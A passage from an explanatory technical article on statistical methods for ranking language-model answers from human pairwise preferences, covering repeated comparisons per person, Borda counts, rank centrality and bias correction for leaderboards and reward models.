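with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since p^k is the chance that a person picks the same answer k times in a row, k labels are enough to estimate the k-th term without bias. With d labels per person, developers can estimate the first d terms and average the result over people.

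For X and Y, the average of the first d terms is:

| Comparisons per person | Estimated lead of X over Y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.006 |
| 5 | −0.023 |

A second comparison cannot change the order, because p² − (1 − p)² equals 2p − 1, the same as the first term. The ranking is correct only with five or more comparisons, and the estimate approaches −0.8 slowly because the firm minority almost never picks X.

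In general, the error from stopping at d terms shrinks exponentially with d. If the smallest gap in average utility is Δ, the number of comparisons needed per person therefore grows only as log(1/Δ). A more obvious method estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. The cap creates a bias that shrinks slowly, and the number of comparisons needed per person grows at least as fast as 1/Δ².

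Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on the logarithm. The probability of any sequence of d choices is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations produce identical data if the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d are the same in both. The log odds are not a polynomial in p, so the two populations' average log odds can still differ, even in sign. Halpern and colleagues show that two comparisons per person can be enough, but they assume that utilities are weighted sums of features. That assumption links different pairs, whereas Aiyer and Shao assume no such link.

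The method can use few comparisons per person on average. A randomized version chooses at random how many of each person's comparisons to use, and gives the later terms extra weight to compensate. The expected number per person stays constant as Δ shrinks, and in one set of simulations it ranged from 1 to 2.24. But the method sometimes needs a long series of comparisons from one person, and Chatbot Arena's dataset from January 2024 averaged fewer than three votes per user.

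Independence between a person's repeated choices is the most doubtful assumption, because people remember what they chose. If everyone repeats their first choice, the estimated lead becomes a positive multiple of 2p − 1, where p is the pooled win rate, and the method again ranks answers by majority. Asking the same question repeatedly also can't correct for differences in people's steepness or attention, or for their defaults, because these affect every choice a person makes.

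### Choosing the summary first

Developers can also decide what the scores should summarize before fitting a model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* defines the scores as an explicit function of the full table of win rates, averaged over prompts. The function can be the unweighted least-squares fit mentioned earlier, the Borda count, or rank centrality. Rank centrality uses a random walk between answers, in which the chance of moving to another answer is proportional to how often it beats the current one. An answer's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

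These functions can disagree even when the win rates are known exactly. With win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%:

| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Least squares on log odds | 0.27 | 0.60 | −0.87 |
| Rank centrality | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Someone still has to choose between them, but the choice is now explicit and no longer depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the 80% cycle, giving one pair 80% of the comparisons made a Bradley–Terry fit rank that pair's answers first and last. Borda counts computed from separately estimated win rates converge to 50% for all three answers under any mix that includes every pair, and the mix affects only their precision. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of A's Borda count is about 0.5 percentage points if the pairs are equally common and 0.7 if 80% of the comparisons are between A and B.

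When win rates vary by prompt, they can't all be estimated separately, so the method predicts them with any machine-learning model and then uses the labels to correct the error in the resulting scores. The correction weights each label in inverse proportion to the probability that its pair was selected for that prompt. In simulations with 3,000 prompts, nominal 95% confidence intervals for the Borda scores contained the true values in 97% of runs with the correction and 15% without it. In another simulation, an estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was more accurate than the corrected least-squares scores when that model held and less accurate when it did not.

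The guarantee requires every pair to have some chance of appearing for every prompt, and the estimates become unstable when that chance is tiny. It also requires that, for a given prompt, whether someone labels a pair doesn't depend on which answer they prefer. If people label pairs mainly when they strongly dislike an answer, the estimates converge to the win rates among the people who labeled, and the correction cannot remove that bias.

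The method suits a leaderboard, which has a fixed list of models. A reward model has to score answers that are not on a fixed list, so its developers would have to choose which other answers to compare each one with. For a Borda count, they would choose a distribution of comparison answers, and near-duplicates in that distribution would affect the scores unless the developers reweighted them.
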